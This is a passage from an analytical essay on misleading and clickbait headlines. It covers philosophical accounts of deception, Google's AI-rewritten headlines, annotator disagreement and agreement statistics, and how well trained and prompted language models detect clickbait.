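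Exaggeration that nobody believes can't deceive on either account. Few readers take "mind-blowing" literally in "12 Mind-blowing Ways to Eat Polenta". However, people usually tone an exaggeration down instead of discarding it. Saul gives the example of a gardener with a terrible tomato crop who says "We've got tomatoes coming out of our ears". No listener takes this literally, but they will believe that he has a great many tomatoes, as he intends. He has deceived them, though his statement wouldn't typically count as a lie because he was speaking metaphorically.

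An exaggerated headline is deceptive if it leaves readers believing something false even after they discount the exaggeration. Readers who ignore "Sensation" in the headline about Niko Kovač believe nothing false, so that headline is sensational but not deceptive. Readers of Rony's "Doctors Shocked: Drinking Hot Tea Might Kill You!" may discount the shock and still conclude that tea is the danger.

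### Four histories of one headline

The hot-tea headline could have come about in several ways. Imagine four histories, with the headline and the article exactly the same in each.

| How the headline came about | Misleading? | Sensational? | Deceptive on the standard definition? | Deceptive on Krstić's functional account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hurried editor misread the study | Yes | No | No | No, if it was a one-off error |
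| An editor wanted drama and thought it would mislead no one | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the habit survives because it misleads |
| An editor knew readers would blame tea, and wanted them to | Yes | Only if she also meant to excite | Yes | Yes |
| Software tested ten versions and kept the most clicked | Yes | Not by anyone's design | No, unless someone knew and accepted the result | Yes, if the version won by misleading |

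The headline is misleading in every row because whether it misleads depends only on the headline, the article and a reasonable reader. Whether the same headline is sensational varies by row because that depends on whether someone meant to excite readers. The editor who wanted drama dropped "very" to make the danger seem closer.

The hurried editor believes what her readers will come to believe. Like Steffi when she gets the facts about the talk wrong, she counts as a deceiver only under a definition as wide as Chisholm and Feehan's, which allows for unintentional deception. A single benefit to the outlet doesn't change this. Benefit would begin to matter if the outlet quickly corrected the mistakes that drove readers away and left alone those that attracted them. The errors would still be honest, but the outlet would be selecting for misleading ones, and the sender-benefit definition would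 apply to the headlines that stayed up.

The editor who wanted drama is more like Steffi talking about the wrong Lewis. She knows the facts, her words are true, and she doesn't foresee how people will take them. She may be careless, since foreseeing this is part of her job, but carelessness isn't an intention to cause a false belief. On the functional account, she could still be deceptive without being deceitful, like the women who used belladonna. This would be the case if she learned from colleagues to cut words like "very", and they kept doing it because it alarmed people whom the story didn't concern.

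The accounts agree that the editor who knew and wanted readers to blame tea deceived them, provided that at least one reader believed tea was to blame. She did it by paltering. The case is awkward for the functional account, though. If function depends on past success, a newly invented trick has no function yet. Krstić treats intentional deceit as a kind of functional deception, but this explains old tricks better than new ones.

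The software is the most difficult case. Nobody intended anything about tea. The software has no beliefs about what causes cancer and keeps whichever version gets the most clicks, which is a more automatic version of how Upworthy's staff tested their finalists. Under the standard definition, this isn't deception because there is no deceiver. The functional account seems well suited to this case because ten versions compete and one survives. Under that account, though, the winner is deceptive only if it won *because* it misled people, and it could have won because "tea" is a short, familiar word.

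Testing a second version could help to decide whether the "Hot tea" headline succeeded by misleading readers. Suppose the software had also tried "Very hot tea linked to increased risk of esophageal cancer", which is almost the same length and just as dramatic. If both versions got the same number of clicks, leaving out "very" didn't cause the headline's success. If "Hot tea" did better, and the extra clicks came from people who drink their tea warm and thought they were in danger, it succeeded by misleading them. Click counts alone don't show this, so someone would also have to ask readers what they believed.

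Another oddity is that the same headline merely misleads people who see it during the test but deceives people who see it an hour later, because it acquires its function by winning the test. A defender could answer that the function belongs to the older practice of click-testing, or to a style of headline with a long record of success. This is reasonable, but then whether one headline is deceptive depends on the history of many others.

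The people who run the software may still be deceiving readers. An editor may notice that the winning headlines tend to mislead, but keep using the software because she likes the traffic. Philosophers call this oblique intention. A man who bombs a bus to kill his wife obliquely intends the deaths of the other passengers, because he foresees them and goes ahead. If oblique intention is enough for deception, the editor comes close to meeting the standard definition. However, she may never have read the winning headline, in which case she has no belief about whether tea itself is dangerous. Counting her as a deceiver would then take Carson's version of the definition, which requires only that she not believe the claim is true.

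### Headlines rewritten by AI

Google's AI-written headlines have created false impressions that no human writer intended. Google experimented with them in late 2025 in Discover, the personalised feed in its smartphone app, and decided in January 2026 to keep them for what it calls "trending topics". Many misrepresented the stories they accompanied, according to Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026). The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) describes one that read "US reverses foreign drone ban" and promoted a PCMag article that reported the opposite.

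In March 2026 the technology site The Verge reported that Google was also replacing headlines in ordinary search results. In one Verge headline, a journalist had tried the "cheat on everything" AI tool and found that it didn't help with cheating on anything. Google shortened the headline to "'Cheat on everything' AI tool". The Verge complained that this "almost sounds like we're endorsing a product" that the site didn't recommend, as quoted in Briefly's *Google Search is now using AI to replace headlines*.

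Google described the search test as small and told CJR that it had no plans to roll the feature out. It also said that anything it launched from the test would not use a generative model, according to heise online's *Google rewrites headlines in search results with AI*. Publishers had some reason to be sceptical. Google had also called the Discover test small, and it became a feature about a month later, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It’s Testing Them In Search*. Tobitt's (2026) *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* reported that by June 2026 Discover appeared to be grouping publishers' related stories under a prominent AI summary.

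The drone headline is explicitly false. The shortened Verge headline states nothing, but it misleads implicitly by leaving out the one thing the journalist found. Neither looks like deception on the standard definition, because no one at Google seems to have wanted people to believe that the US had lifted its drone ban or that The Verge liked the cheating tool. Carson's revision doesn't obviously change this, because it still requires someone to cause the false belief intentionally.

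Under the functional account, it is also unclear whether Google's rewritten headlines are deceptive. A system that shortens headlines will sometimes cut a crucial word, which is a malfunction. The rewrites would count as deception if Google kept certain styles because the false impressions they created brought more clicks. Google told The Verge that it wanted to match headlines to searches and encourage people to engage with web pages. Those aims could lead it to favor misleading headlines, but nothing Google has said shows that they did.

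Readers can also form a false belief about who wrote the headline. Android Authority notes that Google presents the AI-titled stories much like ordinary news stories, so readers may blame publishers for misleading titles. Anyone who infers The Verge's motives from the shortened headline is judging the wrong author. Google, unlike its readers, knows which headlines it has rewritten. If it wanted readers to think the publisher had written those headlines, it would be deceiving them about authorship even when the headlines were accurate. If it didn't consider what readers would think, it misled them without deceiving them.

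An honest error may also become deception after someone learns of it. Suppose a publisher tells Google that a headline contradicts its article, and Google chooses to leave it up. Google now knows the headline is false and is allowing new readers to believe it. Chisholm and Feehan would call that deception by omission. A stricter philosopher would ask whether Google left the headline up to mislead people or because fixing it was too much trouble.

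## How headlines are labelled and why annotators disagree

Whether a headline is misleading depends on what a reasonable reader would conclude from it. To estimate this, researchers ask a few annotators, usually three or five, to judge each headline, and combine their votes into a label. A model's score is the share of headlines on which its answer matches the label. Annotators disagree often enough that it isn't always clear which answer a model should match.

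### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two annotators read the same 100 headlines, and each flags 20 of them as misleading. Ten headlines are on both lists, and 70 are on neither. The annotators agree on 80 headlines out of 100, which sounds good. But two people who each flagged 20 headlines at random would agree on 68 on average, because they would both flag about 4 and both pass about 64. Chance-corrected measures ask how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the annotators covered:

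kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The value here is low because each annotator confirmed only half of the other's flags. If both had flagged 50 headlines and still agreed on 80, they would have been expected to agree on 50 by chance, and kappa would be 0.60. The same raw agreement gives a lower kappa when misleading headlines are rare, because annotators who label most headlines as fine will often agree by chance.

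This version, Cohen's kappa, is for two annotators. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. Krippendorff's alpha also works when votes are missing and can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised it, suggested 0.8 as the standard for firm conclusions and about 0.67 as the minimum for tentative ones.

None of these measures shows that the annotators are right. Three annotators who all stop reading before the paragraph about other hot drinks could agree perfectly that the hot-tea headline is fine.

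### Asking an easier question

Sung, Boyd-Graber and Hassan (2023), in *Not all Fake News is Written*, collected 2,247 news videos that 52 media outlets had posted on Facebook between 2014 and 2016. They wanted three crowdworkers to judge whether each headline misled people about its video. In a pilot, they asked how well the headline represented the video, but workers understood "represents" in different ways. The researchers concluded that asking directly whether a headline was misleading was too ambiguous.

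They replaced it with a series of smaller questions. Annotators first decided whether the headline was a statement of fact, an opinion, a question or something else, such as a bare topic. If it was a statement of fact, they said whether they thought it was true, watched the video, and rated the statement again using only what the video showed. If it was a question, they wrote down what they expected to see and later said whether the video helped answer it. The answers "mostly false", "false" and "I don't know" all counted as votes for "misleading". For example, the headline "Michelle Obama Gave a Speech to College Freshmen" counted as misleading because the video left it unclear whether any freshmen were there.

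These questions are easier to answer, but they change what the label means. For a factual headline, annotators now judge whether the video makes the statement true. The hot-tea headline could pass that test because its words are accurate. Annotators could choose "the headline does not cover all the content" as a reason only after giving an answer that counted as misleading. The method is therefore better at detecting unsupported statements than true ones that create a false impression.

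Agreement was still moderate among workers selected for reliability. Sung and colleagues first tested workers with headlines they had deliberately made false, for instance by changing "woman" to "man" in a story about dangerous selfies. Among workers who passed, alpha was 0.57 for the labels and 0.33 for the reasons behind them. They also selected workers using MACE, a statistical model that estimates each worker's trustworthiness from the pattern of everyone's votes. Among these workers, agreement was higher on labels (alpha 0.68) but lower on reasons (0.21). MACE tends to favour people who vote as others do, so the higher agreement on labels is partly a result of the selection.

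Annotators can agree that a headline is misleading but disagree about why. For example, all three annotators called "Did This Man Murder A Beautiful Country Music Producer" misleading. One thought the headline gave no related evidence, another objected to its definitive tone, and the third pointed out that the video never mentioned that the woman was a country music producer.

The annotators labelled 341 headlines misleading and 1,906 representative by majority vote. They were unanimous on 1,436 of the representative headlines but on only 159 of the misleading ones, so more than half of the "misleading" labels had a dissenter. They split two to one on the other 652 headlines, 29 percent of the collection. Requiring all three votes for a "misleading" label would give it to 7 percent of the collection, while requiring only one would give it to 36 percent.

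With three votes per headline, these counts imply that any two annotators agreed about 81 percent of the time, and that alpha for the whole collection was only about 0.38, much like the invented pair above. The published agreement values are higher, perhaps because they describe only part of the labelling.

### What the video models got wrong

Sung and colleagues tested two models that process video as well as text, and scored them by F1, which combines recall (the share of misleading headlines a model catches) and precision (the share of its flags that are correct). The models scored 0.53 and 0.56, but only when the input included the annotators' reasons, which reveal much of the answer. Without those reasons, the best score was 0.26. On the headlines the annotators had disagreed on, the models scored 0.12 and 0.10 even with the reasons.

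Part of that drop may have come from a lack of training data, because the team trained the models for this test on the split headlines alone, which left far fewer examples. These models are also much weaker than current ones. But even a better model would be scored against a two-to-one vote on each split headline, and three different annotators might have voted the other way.

The team also tested whether the task was just one of judging entailment, that is, if the headline follows from what the video says. They ran an entailment model on the headlines and transcripts and found a statistically significant relationship between its scores and the labels, but also clear mismatches. The headline "The sounds of emotions" scored a fairly high 0.71, although annotators had called it misleading for leaving out much of the video. "There is a double standard" scored only 0.20, although annotators had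 called it representative.

The second example is weaker evidence than it looks, because its low score probably comes from the method. Someone in that video says "of course, there's a double standard", so the headline does follow from the transcript. But the score was an average over many pieces of the transcript, and most sentences in any video don't support its headline by themselves. The first example is better, because a headline can follow from a video and still leave out what matters.

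Sung and colleagues looked for wording that an earlier study had associated with clickbait and found less of it in their misleading headlines. Superlatives scored 0.06 on their measure, compared with 0.30 in the earlier study, and question words such as "what" and "who" scored 0.40, compared with 0.70. Some of the difference may come from the subject, since the earlier study covered health news and many of these videos were political. Still, the result fits the distinction between clickbait and misleading headlines, and a system that looks for clickbait wording will miss many headlines that mislead.

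### Degrees of clickbait

Nearly every post with a link is written to attract clicks, so annotators who can only answer yes or no have to decide how much effort to attract clicks counts as clickbait. For *Crowdsourcing a Large Corpus of Clickbait on Twitter*, Potthast, Gollub and colleagues (2018) instead had five crowdworkers rate each post as not, slightly, considerably or heavily clickbaiting. The resulting Webis Clickbait Corpus 2017 contains 38,517 posts from 27 news publishers.

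Potthast, Gollub, Hagen and Stein (2018), in *The Clickbait Challenge 2017*, explain that the scale measures how heavily a post uses clickbait techniques, without deciding whether the post is clickbait. They put "Illegal immigrant numbers in US hit lowest level in a decade under Barack Obama", which gives the news, at the low end. "Google is the second most powerful brand in the world. See who's first" is further up the scale. A post's picture can also lower its rating by showing what the text withholds.

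The four ratings are converted to the numbers 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, as *Clickbait Detection in Tweets Using Self-attentive Network* (2017) describes, and a post's score is the average of its five ratings. Developers of clickbait classifiers tried to predict that average, which hides disagreement between annotators. For example, a post scores 1/3 if all five annotators rate it "slightly", but also if three rate it "not", one "considerably" and one "heavily".

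Fleiss' kappa was 0.21 on the four-point scale and 0.36 after Potthast and colleagues merged the two lower and the two upper ratings. The first figure is low partly because ordinary kappa counts ratings of "not" and "slightly" as a complete disagreement, just like "not" and "heavily".

Before settling on the scale, the team had ten annotators rate each of 2,992 posts using both a yes-or-no question and the four-point scale. An average of 8.5 of the ten gave the most popular answer to the yes-or-no question, compared with 6.3 on the four-point scale. When the four points were merged into two categories, the average rose to 8.4, so the scale captured more detail while losing almost no agreement on the simpler question. The 8.5 overstates how much annotators agreed, because with only two options at least five of the ten must give the most popular answer.

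Earlier clickbait collections reported kappas of 0.79 to 0.84. Potthast and colleagues explain that these figures overstate agreement because the earlier researchers took their headlines from outlets with very good or very bad reputations, or from web forums that had already sorted them. This left few borderline cases, and annotators could sometimes see where a headline came from. The Webis team instead sampled posts from the most retweeted publishers and got many borderline cases.

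Carelessness among crowdworkers can't explain much of the remaining disagreement. In an earlier and smaller Webis collection, trained experts agreed with each other on the yes-or-no question about as well as crowdworkers did, with a kappa of 0.35 compared with 0.36.

### Sixty headlines and three voting rules

The hot-tea headline comes from a small study of language models by Rony, Haque and colleagues (2024), *Exploring the Potential of the Large Language Models (LLMs) in Identifying Misleading News Headlines*. Three of the researchers picked 60 articles on health, science and technology, and business from 12 outlets, half of which had a reputation for being unreliable. All three read each article and judged whether its headline was misleading. All three thought 18 headlines were misleading, two thought so of another 9, one thought so of 10, and none thought so of the remaining 23.

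The team counted a headline as misleading if even one annotator did, on the grounds that it could then mislead at least one reader. They gave the headlines and articles to GPT-4, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini and asked each model whether the headline was misleading and why. All three models are long out of date, so their scores are now history. But the study reports how the models answered at each level of human agreement, which makes it possible to work out their scores under other voting rules:

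| A headline is misleading if | Misleading headlines | GPT-4 | Gemini | ChatGPT-3.5 | Always answering "not misleading" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least one annotator says so | 37 | 70% | 53% | 60% | 38% |
| at least two say so | 27 | 80% | 63% | 47% | 55% |
| all three say so | 18 | 85% | 72% | 35% | 70% |

Each model's answers are the same in every row. ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher than Gemini under the first rule and much lower under the other two because it flagged 55 of the 60 headlines, which helps only when most of them count as misleading. GPT-4 and Gemini flagged 21 each, so they do better when few headlines count as misleading.

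Correcting for chance removes most of this effect. Under the three rules in order, Cohen's kappa is 0.44, 0.59 and 0.66 for GPT-4; 0.13, 0.24 and 0.36 for Gemini; and almost zero each time for ChatGPT-3.5. The models now rank in the same order under every rule, and ChatGPT-3.5 told misleading headlines from fair ones hardly better than flagging 55 headlines at random would.

Rony and colleagues report 88 percent accuracy for GPT-4, but none of the three rules gives that figure. The precision and recall they report with it are possible only if 26 headlines were misleading and 34 were not, a split they don't explain. They also say ChatGPT-3.5 caught every misleading headline, but by their own counts it missed one that all three annotators had flagged. Rony repeats the 88 percent in his dissertation. The counts by level of agreement are more reliable, because they add up to 60 and match other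 figures in the dissertation.

Those counts also show how often each model flagged headlines that one, two or three people had objected to:

| Annotators who called it misleading | Headlines | GPT-4 flagged | Gemini flagged | ChatGPT-3.5 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 4% | 26% | 91% |
| One | 10 | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| Two | 9 | 33% | 22% | 89% |
| Three | 18 | 83% | 61% | 94% |

GPT-4 flagged more headlines as human doubt increased, though it had no access to the votes. The middle two figures are based on only two and three headlines, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The difference between the top and bottom rows is far too large to be due to chance.

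Rony also scores the models with partial credit. If two of three annotators flagged a headline, a model gets two-thirds of a point for flagging it and one-third for not flagging it. GPT-4 averaged 0.90 on the unanimous headlines and 0.53 on the split ones. Much of that drop comes from the scoring, because the highest possible score on a split headline is 0.67. GPT-4 still did poorly on the split headlines, siding with the majority on 11 of 19, and its average was close to the 0.50 expected from random guessing.

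### Journalists judge the models' reasons

Agreement on a label is little evidence of the reasons behind it, so Rony also had six journalists assess the models' explanations. They rated 30 explanations by GPT-4 and Gemini, covering 15 of the headlines, on seven qualities from 1 to 4. Clarity scored highest, averaging 3.46, and correctness averaged 3.13. The journalists also disagreed with each other, and their agreement on a measure suited to numerical ratings ranged from 0.34 for usefulness to 0.53 for how well an explanation acknowledged ambiguity.

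The models' explanations were rated no lower when annotators had disagreed about the headline. For correctness, GPT-4's explanations averaged 3.33 on both unanimous and split headlines, while Gemini's averaged 2.73 on unanimous headlines and 3.14 on split ones. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with 15 headlines only a very large difference would have been.

The journalists' comments are more informative than their scores. One said that an explanation of a headline about a COVID immunity policy didn't mention any ambiguity. Another noticed that an explanation didn't address the word "illegal", which suggested more of a scandal than the article supported. For a story about Florida and childhood vaccination, an explanation didn't clearly distinguish the view of the state's top health official from the state's policy. All of these headlines had divided the annotators,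 and the explanations mostly covered the facts and not what the wording implied.

A model can also agree with the annotators for a different reason. All three annotators flagged "Pandemic deaths among pregnant Americans are now 'surging'". One explained that the article reported a rise of around 40 percent in deaths among pregnant women without showing how many of those deaths COVID had caused. Gemini also flagged the headline, but because it gave no context for the surge, such as the Delta variant. GPT-4 judged the headline a fair account of the article. Scoring only the labels would mark Gemini right and GPT-4 wrong, even though neither model raised the annotator's objection.

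Finally, two journalism graduate students scored the models' explanations and human ones from 0 to 2. ChatGPT had reworded the human explanations so that their style wouldn't stand out. People were clearly better at pointing out missing context, with their explanations averaging 1.70, compared with 1.20 for GPT-4's and 0.90 for Gemini's. For noticing slanted framing, the averages were 1.57, 0.87 and 0.70. Some of the gap follows from the models' verdicts, since an explanation that defends a headline is less likely to mention its faults.

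### Four causes of disagreement

Rony also interviewed 12 journalists, several of them still students, and 12 regular news readers. Each read four articles, two with misleading headlines. The interviews and the labelling studies suggest four reasons why sensible people label the same headline differently.

Annotators can disagree because they imagine different readers. One journalist, with a careful reader in mind, complained that people "project assumptions" onto headlines. One reader expected to take headlines on trust and said it shouldn't be up to her to work out whether they are misleading. In the 60-headline study, one annotator had assumed that a finding about death rates applied to all ages, but the research behind the headline covered only people over 60. An annotator who imagined a reader familiar with such research might not have labelled that headline misleading. Instructions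 could reduce this disagreement by describing the reader, for example as an adult with no special knowledge who sees only the headline.

Even annotators who imagine the same reader can set different thresholds. One of the readers objected to a headline saying that protection against COVID had been "wiped out" when it had only been reduced, but another person could notice the same exaggeration and think it too small to matter. Such habits seem fairly stable. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another differed in how readily they used each label and in how often they agreed with one another. A graded scale like the Webis one helps because a strict and a lenient annotator can both record that they see a slight problem.

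Some annotators lack knowledge that others have. A journalism student told Rony that misleading headlines are hard to spot for people who don't know the subject. An annotator who doesn't know that an association may not be causal will find nothing wrong with many health headlines. Others miss something in front of them, as the early Webis crowdworkers did when they overlooked the pictures attached to posts. In these cases, a majority vote can overrule the only annotator who is right. Adding more annotators won't help if they lack the same knowledge, but giving them a short note with the relevant facts might.

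The last cause of disagreement is that people consider whether the writer meant to mislead, even though the labelling instructions didn't include that question. One reader said she would probably read a source less if she felt it was trying to mislead her, and a journalism intern defended newsrooms that exaggerate for clicks, saying they don't necessarily want to mislead. An annotator who treats "misleading" as an accusation may not apply the label when the mistake looks honest, while one who considers only the headline's effect will. None of these studies recorded what annotators thought about intent, so how often this happens is unknown.

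Potthast and colleagues deliberately based their labels on what readers perceive rather than what publishers intend, because proving malicious intent is "virtually impossible". They acknowledge that annotators therefore can't report a manipulation they don't notice. Asking about intent separately would at least keep annotators' suspicions out of the other label. It would still record only the intent that readers perceive, unlike a method that gives writers an aim before they start.

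The video study found little sign that annotators' political views were a fifth cause of disagreement. Democrats voted "misleading" 22.9 percent of the time, Republicans 22.6 percent and independents 33 percent, but the overall relationship between politics and labels was not statistically significant.

### Noise or information

Researchers long treated disagreement as noise around a correct answer and tried to remove it with clearer instructions, stricter selection and majority votes. The Webis project gives this view some support. In its pilots, workers kept mistaking gossip for clickbait until the team added a warning to the instructions. The team also rejected 35.9 percent of the work submitted, which did not reflect considered opinions and often came from people who got obvious posts wrong.

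Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, take the opposite side. They separate mistakes, such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button, from what they call human label variation, which comes from real ambiguity or differences in outlook. They cite a study of two datasets of human preferences between AI answers, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30 percent of the items and error accounted for less than a quarter of those cases. They conclude that researchers should publish each annotator's votes and treat the variety as valuable in itself. That conclusion is too strong for headlines, because people may legitimately prefer different styles of answer, but whether a headline leaves most readers with a false belief is partly a question of fact.

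A statistical case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that annotators' disagreement came largely from stable differences between them, and that some pairs consistently agreed. Random slips wouldn't produce that pattern. But stability doesn't show that a view is worth keeping, because an annotator who has misunderstood the instructions will also be consistent.

Among the 60 headlines, GPT-4 flagged 83 percent of those that all three annotators objected to, but only three of the nine that two of the three objected to. If every headline had one correct label and annotators only made occasional slips, as the noise view holds, most of those nine would be plainly misleading headlines that one person had missed, and GPT-4 should have flagged most of them. Nine headlines are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that these headlines were less clear and that the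 dissenting votes reflected that.

Quality control can remove genuine disagreement along with the errors. The Webis team checked for workers who tended towards the extreme ratings or didn't use the whole scale. Some were surely clicking without reading, but others may have had a strict view of clickbait and applied it consistently. The ratings alone would not always be enough to tell the two groups apart.

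*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proves mathematically that forcing annotators to choose one answer loses information even if nobody makes a mistake. If half of a group votes "misleading", the members may all be certain and disagree, or they may all think both answers are defensible and pick one because they have to. The votes are identical, but any verdict would draw objections in the first case and none in the second. Letting annotators mark every answer they find acceptable would distinguish the two cases.

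*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not class disagreement as signal or noise in advance. That is sensible for headlines, because the answer depends on why the annotators disagree. Disagreement is noise when someone has overlooked the picture. When annotators have imagined different readers, it is informative, since it suggests that the headline will mislead some of its audience. Even a minority could be a lot of people if the headline gets millions of views, although three annotators are far too few to estimate its size. When annotators apply different thresholds, their disagreement shows that the label depends on how much distortion one chooses to tolerate, but it adds nothing about what readers believe. If the split comes from unstated views about intent, the annotators were answering different questions, and averaging their votes makes no sense.

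If a model produced the labels, the data would no longer show the disagreement, but these choices would still be unsettled. Publishing each annotator's vote and the reasons for it is more useful. Readers of the 60-headline study can see that GPT-4's accuracy was 70, 80 or 85 percent depending on the rule only because Rony and colleagues reported how many annotators had objected to each group of headlines.

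## Detecting clickbait from the wording of the headline

The simplest clickbait detectors classify a headline by its wording alone. They need little enough computation to check every link on a page, and several score above 90 percent. Those scores measure agreement with labels, so their meaning depends on where the labels came from. In one widely used collection, the labels largely reflect which website published the headline.

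### From headline to label

The detector that Michaluk and colleagues built for *Click it or Leave it* works in four steps:

1. An OpenAI model converts the headline into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Headlines with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. A program measures 15 features of the wording, such as how many superlatives it contains and how easy it is to read.
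3. A classifier combines the embedding and the features into a score from 0 to 1. This one, XGBoost, learns from labelled headlines by building many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.
4. A headline that scores at least 0.5 counts as clickbait. A lower threshold would catch more clickbait but raise more false alarms.

The features used to detect clickbait reflect the habits of its writers. "You" sounds informal and personal, superlatives exaggerate, and a number often announces a list. A "this" or "he" that refers to nothing in the headline creates a curiosity gap. Clickbait also tends to contain few names and facts.

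*Clickbait detection* (Kuntur, Ningrum and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cues in a headline's wording to two scores, "baitness" and informativeness. "You Won't Believe What This Celebrity Did!" scores 0.82 for baitness and 0.18 for informativeness. It has an exclamation mark and the word "you", and it leaves out who the celebrity is and what happened. "Study Finds 23% Increase in Solar Adoption Across Europe" scores 0.21 for baitness and 0.79 for informativeness, since it includes a figure, a subject and a place.

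Michaluk and colleagues published a formula for baitness:

baitness = (eye-catch + curiosity + sentiment + ease of reading) / 4

- Eye-catch depends on numbers, capital letters and punctuation such as "!" and "?".
- Curiosity is the square root of a quarter of the total of second-person pronouns, superlatives (counted double), typical clickbait words, and speculative words such as "may".
- Sentiment measures how emotional and subjective the wording is.
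- Ease of reading combines a standard readability formula with the share of very common words.

No part can exceed 1. The table shows the three parts that can be calculated by hand for three headlines about tea. It leaves out the fourth, sentiment, which requires a word list.

| Headline | Eye-catch | Curiosity | Ease of reading | Baitness without sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot tea linked to increased risk of esophageal cancer | 0.02 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
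| Very hot drinks linked to increased risk of esophageal cancer | 0.02 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Doctors Shocked: Drinking Hot Tea Might Kill You! | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The misleading headline and its correction score almost the same. Rony's clickbait version scores about four times as high, although it leaves readers with much the same false belief about tea as the misleading headline does.

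The formula can penalise a correction because it counts "may" and "might" as bait. These words can tease readers, but careful writers also use them to express doubt. Adding one "may" to a headline with no other curiosity cues raises its baitness by 0.125. Rony found that adding a sign of uncertainty helped readers, but this formula would score some such corrections as more like clickbait. A trained classifier learns its own weights and may treat "may" differently, but its only input is still the headline.

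### What an F1 of 91 percent means

Michaluk and colleagues combined three public collections and drew 20,000 clickbait and 20,000 non-clickbait headlines from them. The full detector, which combined the embedding with the features, reached an F1 of 0.909 on the headlines they held back for testing. The embedding alone scored 0.864 and the features alone 0.821, so each added information that the other lacked.

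Reducing the features to two scores seems to lose that benefit. Kuntur and colleagues got 0.847 with XGBoost, using an embedding and their two scores. The earlier team did better with an embedding alone on a similarly built sample. Kuntur and colleagues' best result, 0.857, came from a faster classifier that links each headline to similar ones.

*ClickGuard* (Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues, July 2026) turned the 0.909 detector into a browser extension. The extension puts coloured warning badges next to links in search results. When someone opens an article, it shows the probability that the headline is clickbait, the reasons for that estimate, and a one- or two-sentence summary that gives away the answer.

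The share of the detector's warnings that are wrong depends on how common clickbait is. In the test, where about half the headlines were clickbait, the detector caught 1,785 of 1,993 clickbait headlines, about 90 percent, and wrongly flagged 150 of the 2,007 others, about 7 percent. On a page where only one headline in ten is clickbait, the same error rates would produce about 67 false alarms for every 90 correct warnings, so more than 40 percent of the warnings would be on ordinary headlines.

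### Trained and prompted models

A general language model can also detect clickbait without special training, given a prompt that describes the task and sometimes includes a few labelled examples. Small models trained on labelled headlines have usually done better, and *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) draws the same conclusion from earlier studies. The table gives the best F1 score for each kind of model in four comparisons.

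| Study | Headlines | Best trained model | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaluk and colleagues | English, mixed collections | 0.91 (hybrid) | 0.84 (Gemini-3 Flash) |
| Anđelić and colleagues | Croatian | 0.78 (BERTić) | 0.73 (Mistral 7B) |
| Mordecki and colleagues | Spanish | 0.84 (BETO) | 0.37 (GPT-4) |
| *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution* | English, half of the material rewritten by AI | 0.91 (BERT) | 0.47 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

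BERT is a small language model from 2018 that researchers often train for a single task. BERTić is a related model for South Slavic languages, and BETO is one for Spanish.

The Spanish result looks the worst for the prompted model, but much of the gap between GPT-4 and BETO may come from different definitions of clickbait. GPT-4 missed three quarters of the clickbait and did worse than a rule that flags every headline containing a question mark, which scored 0.41. Mordecki and colleagues asked GPT-4 only whether the headline was clickbait, without giving it their definition, which excludes sensational headlines that leave nothing out. BETO learned that definition from 2,100 labelled examples.

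Adding examples to the prompt also helped in the English study, raising GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.71 to 0.82. This suggests that the model could recognise the style but needed examples to learn which headlines the labellers counted as clickbait.

In the Croatian study, GPT-4.1 scored an F1 of 0.60 with a bare instruction, 0.68 with examples, and 0.30 with a definition and a list of clickbait features. If F1 refers to the clickbait label, as the other figures suggest, answering "clickbait" every time would have scored higher, at about 0.71. BERTić's advantage over the best prompted model is uncertain because the test contained only about 290 headlines.

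The fourth comparison has a more serious problem, because BERT and the prompted models seem to have been tested on different mixes of headlines. BERT's accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with a test set that was about half clickbait, while those of the prompted models are consistent with one that was only 11 to 16 percent clickbait. The same rates of hits and false alarms give lower precision when clickbait is rarer. On an even mix, Gemini's rates would give an F1 of about 0.69, which is much better than its reported 0.47 but still well below BERT's 0.91.

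Gemini-3 Flash is the newest prompted model in these comparisons, so they provide little evidence about the stronger models released in 2026, which may need fewer examples to work out what a labeller wants.

### A model that argues both sides

In *Acting Flatterers via LLMs Sycophancy*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combine a general model with trained ones and exploit sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with what a user seems to believe. GPT-4o first rates a headline's credibility from 0 to 100, and revises any rating outside 30 to 70 so that there is room to move it. It then writes one argument that the headline is credible and a separate one that it isn't.

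The favourable argument must raise the rating by at least 10 points, to at least 55, and the hostile one must do the reverse. If an argument falls short, GPT-4o explains why and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. Three BERT models then process the headline and the two arguments, and a final classifier classifies the headline.

The team tested the method on three collections, training it separately on each. Each score below is the mean of the F1 for clickbait and the F1 for other headlines.

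| Collection | Test headlines | BERT | GPT-4o with examples | Arguing both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL-Clickbait | 717 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| CD-Clickbait | 600 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| NC-Clickbait | 200 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Zhang and colleagues also report an F1 of 0.958 for clickbait alone on the first collection. With 244 clickbait headlines in the test and an accuracy of 94.5 percent, the highest possible F1 for clickbait is about 0.925. The reported figure is probably the F1 for the other label.

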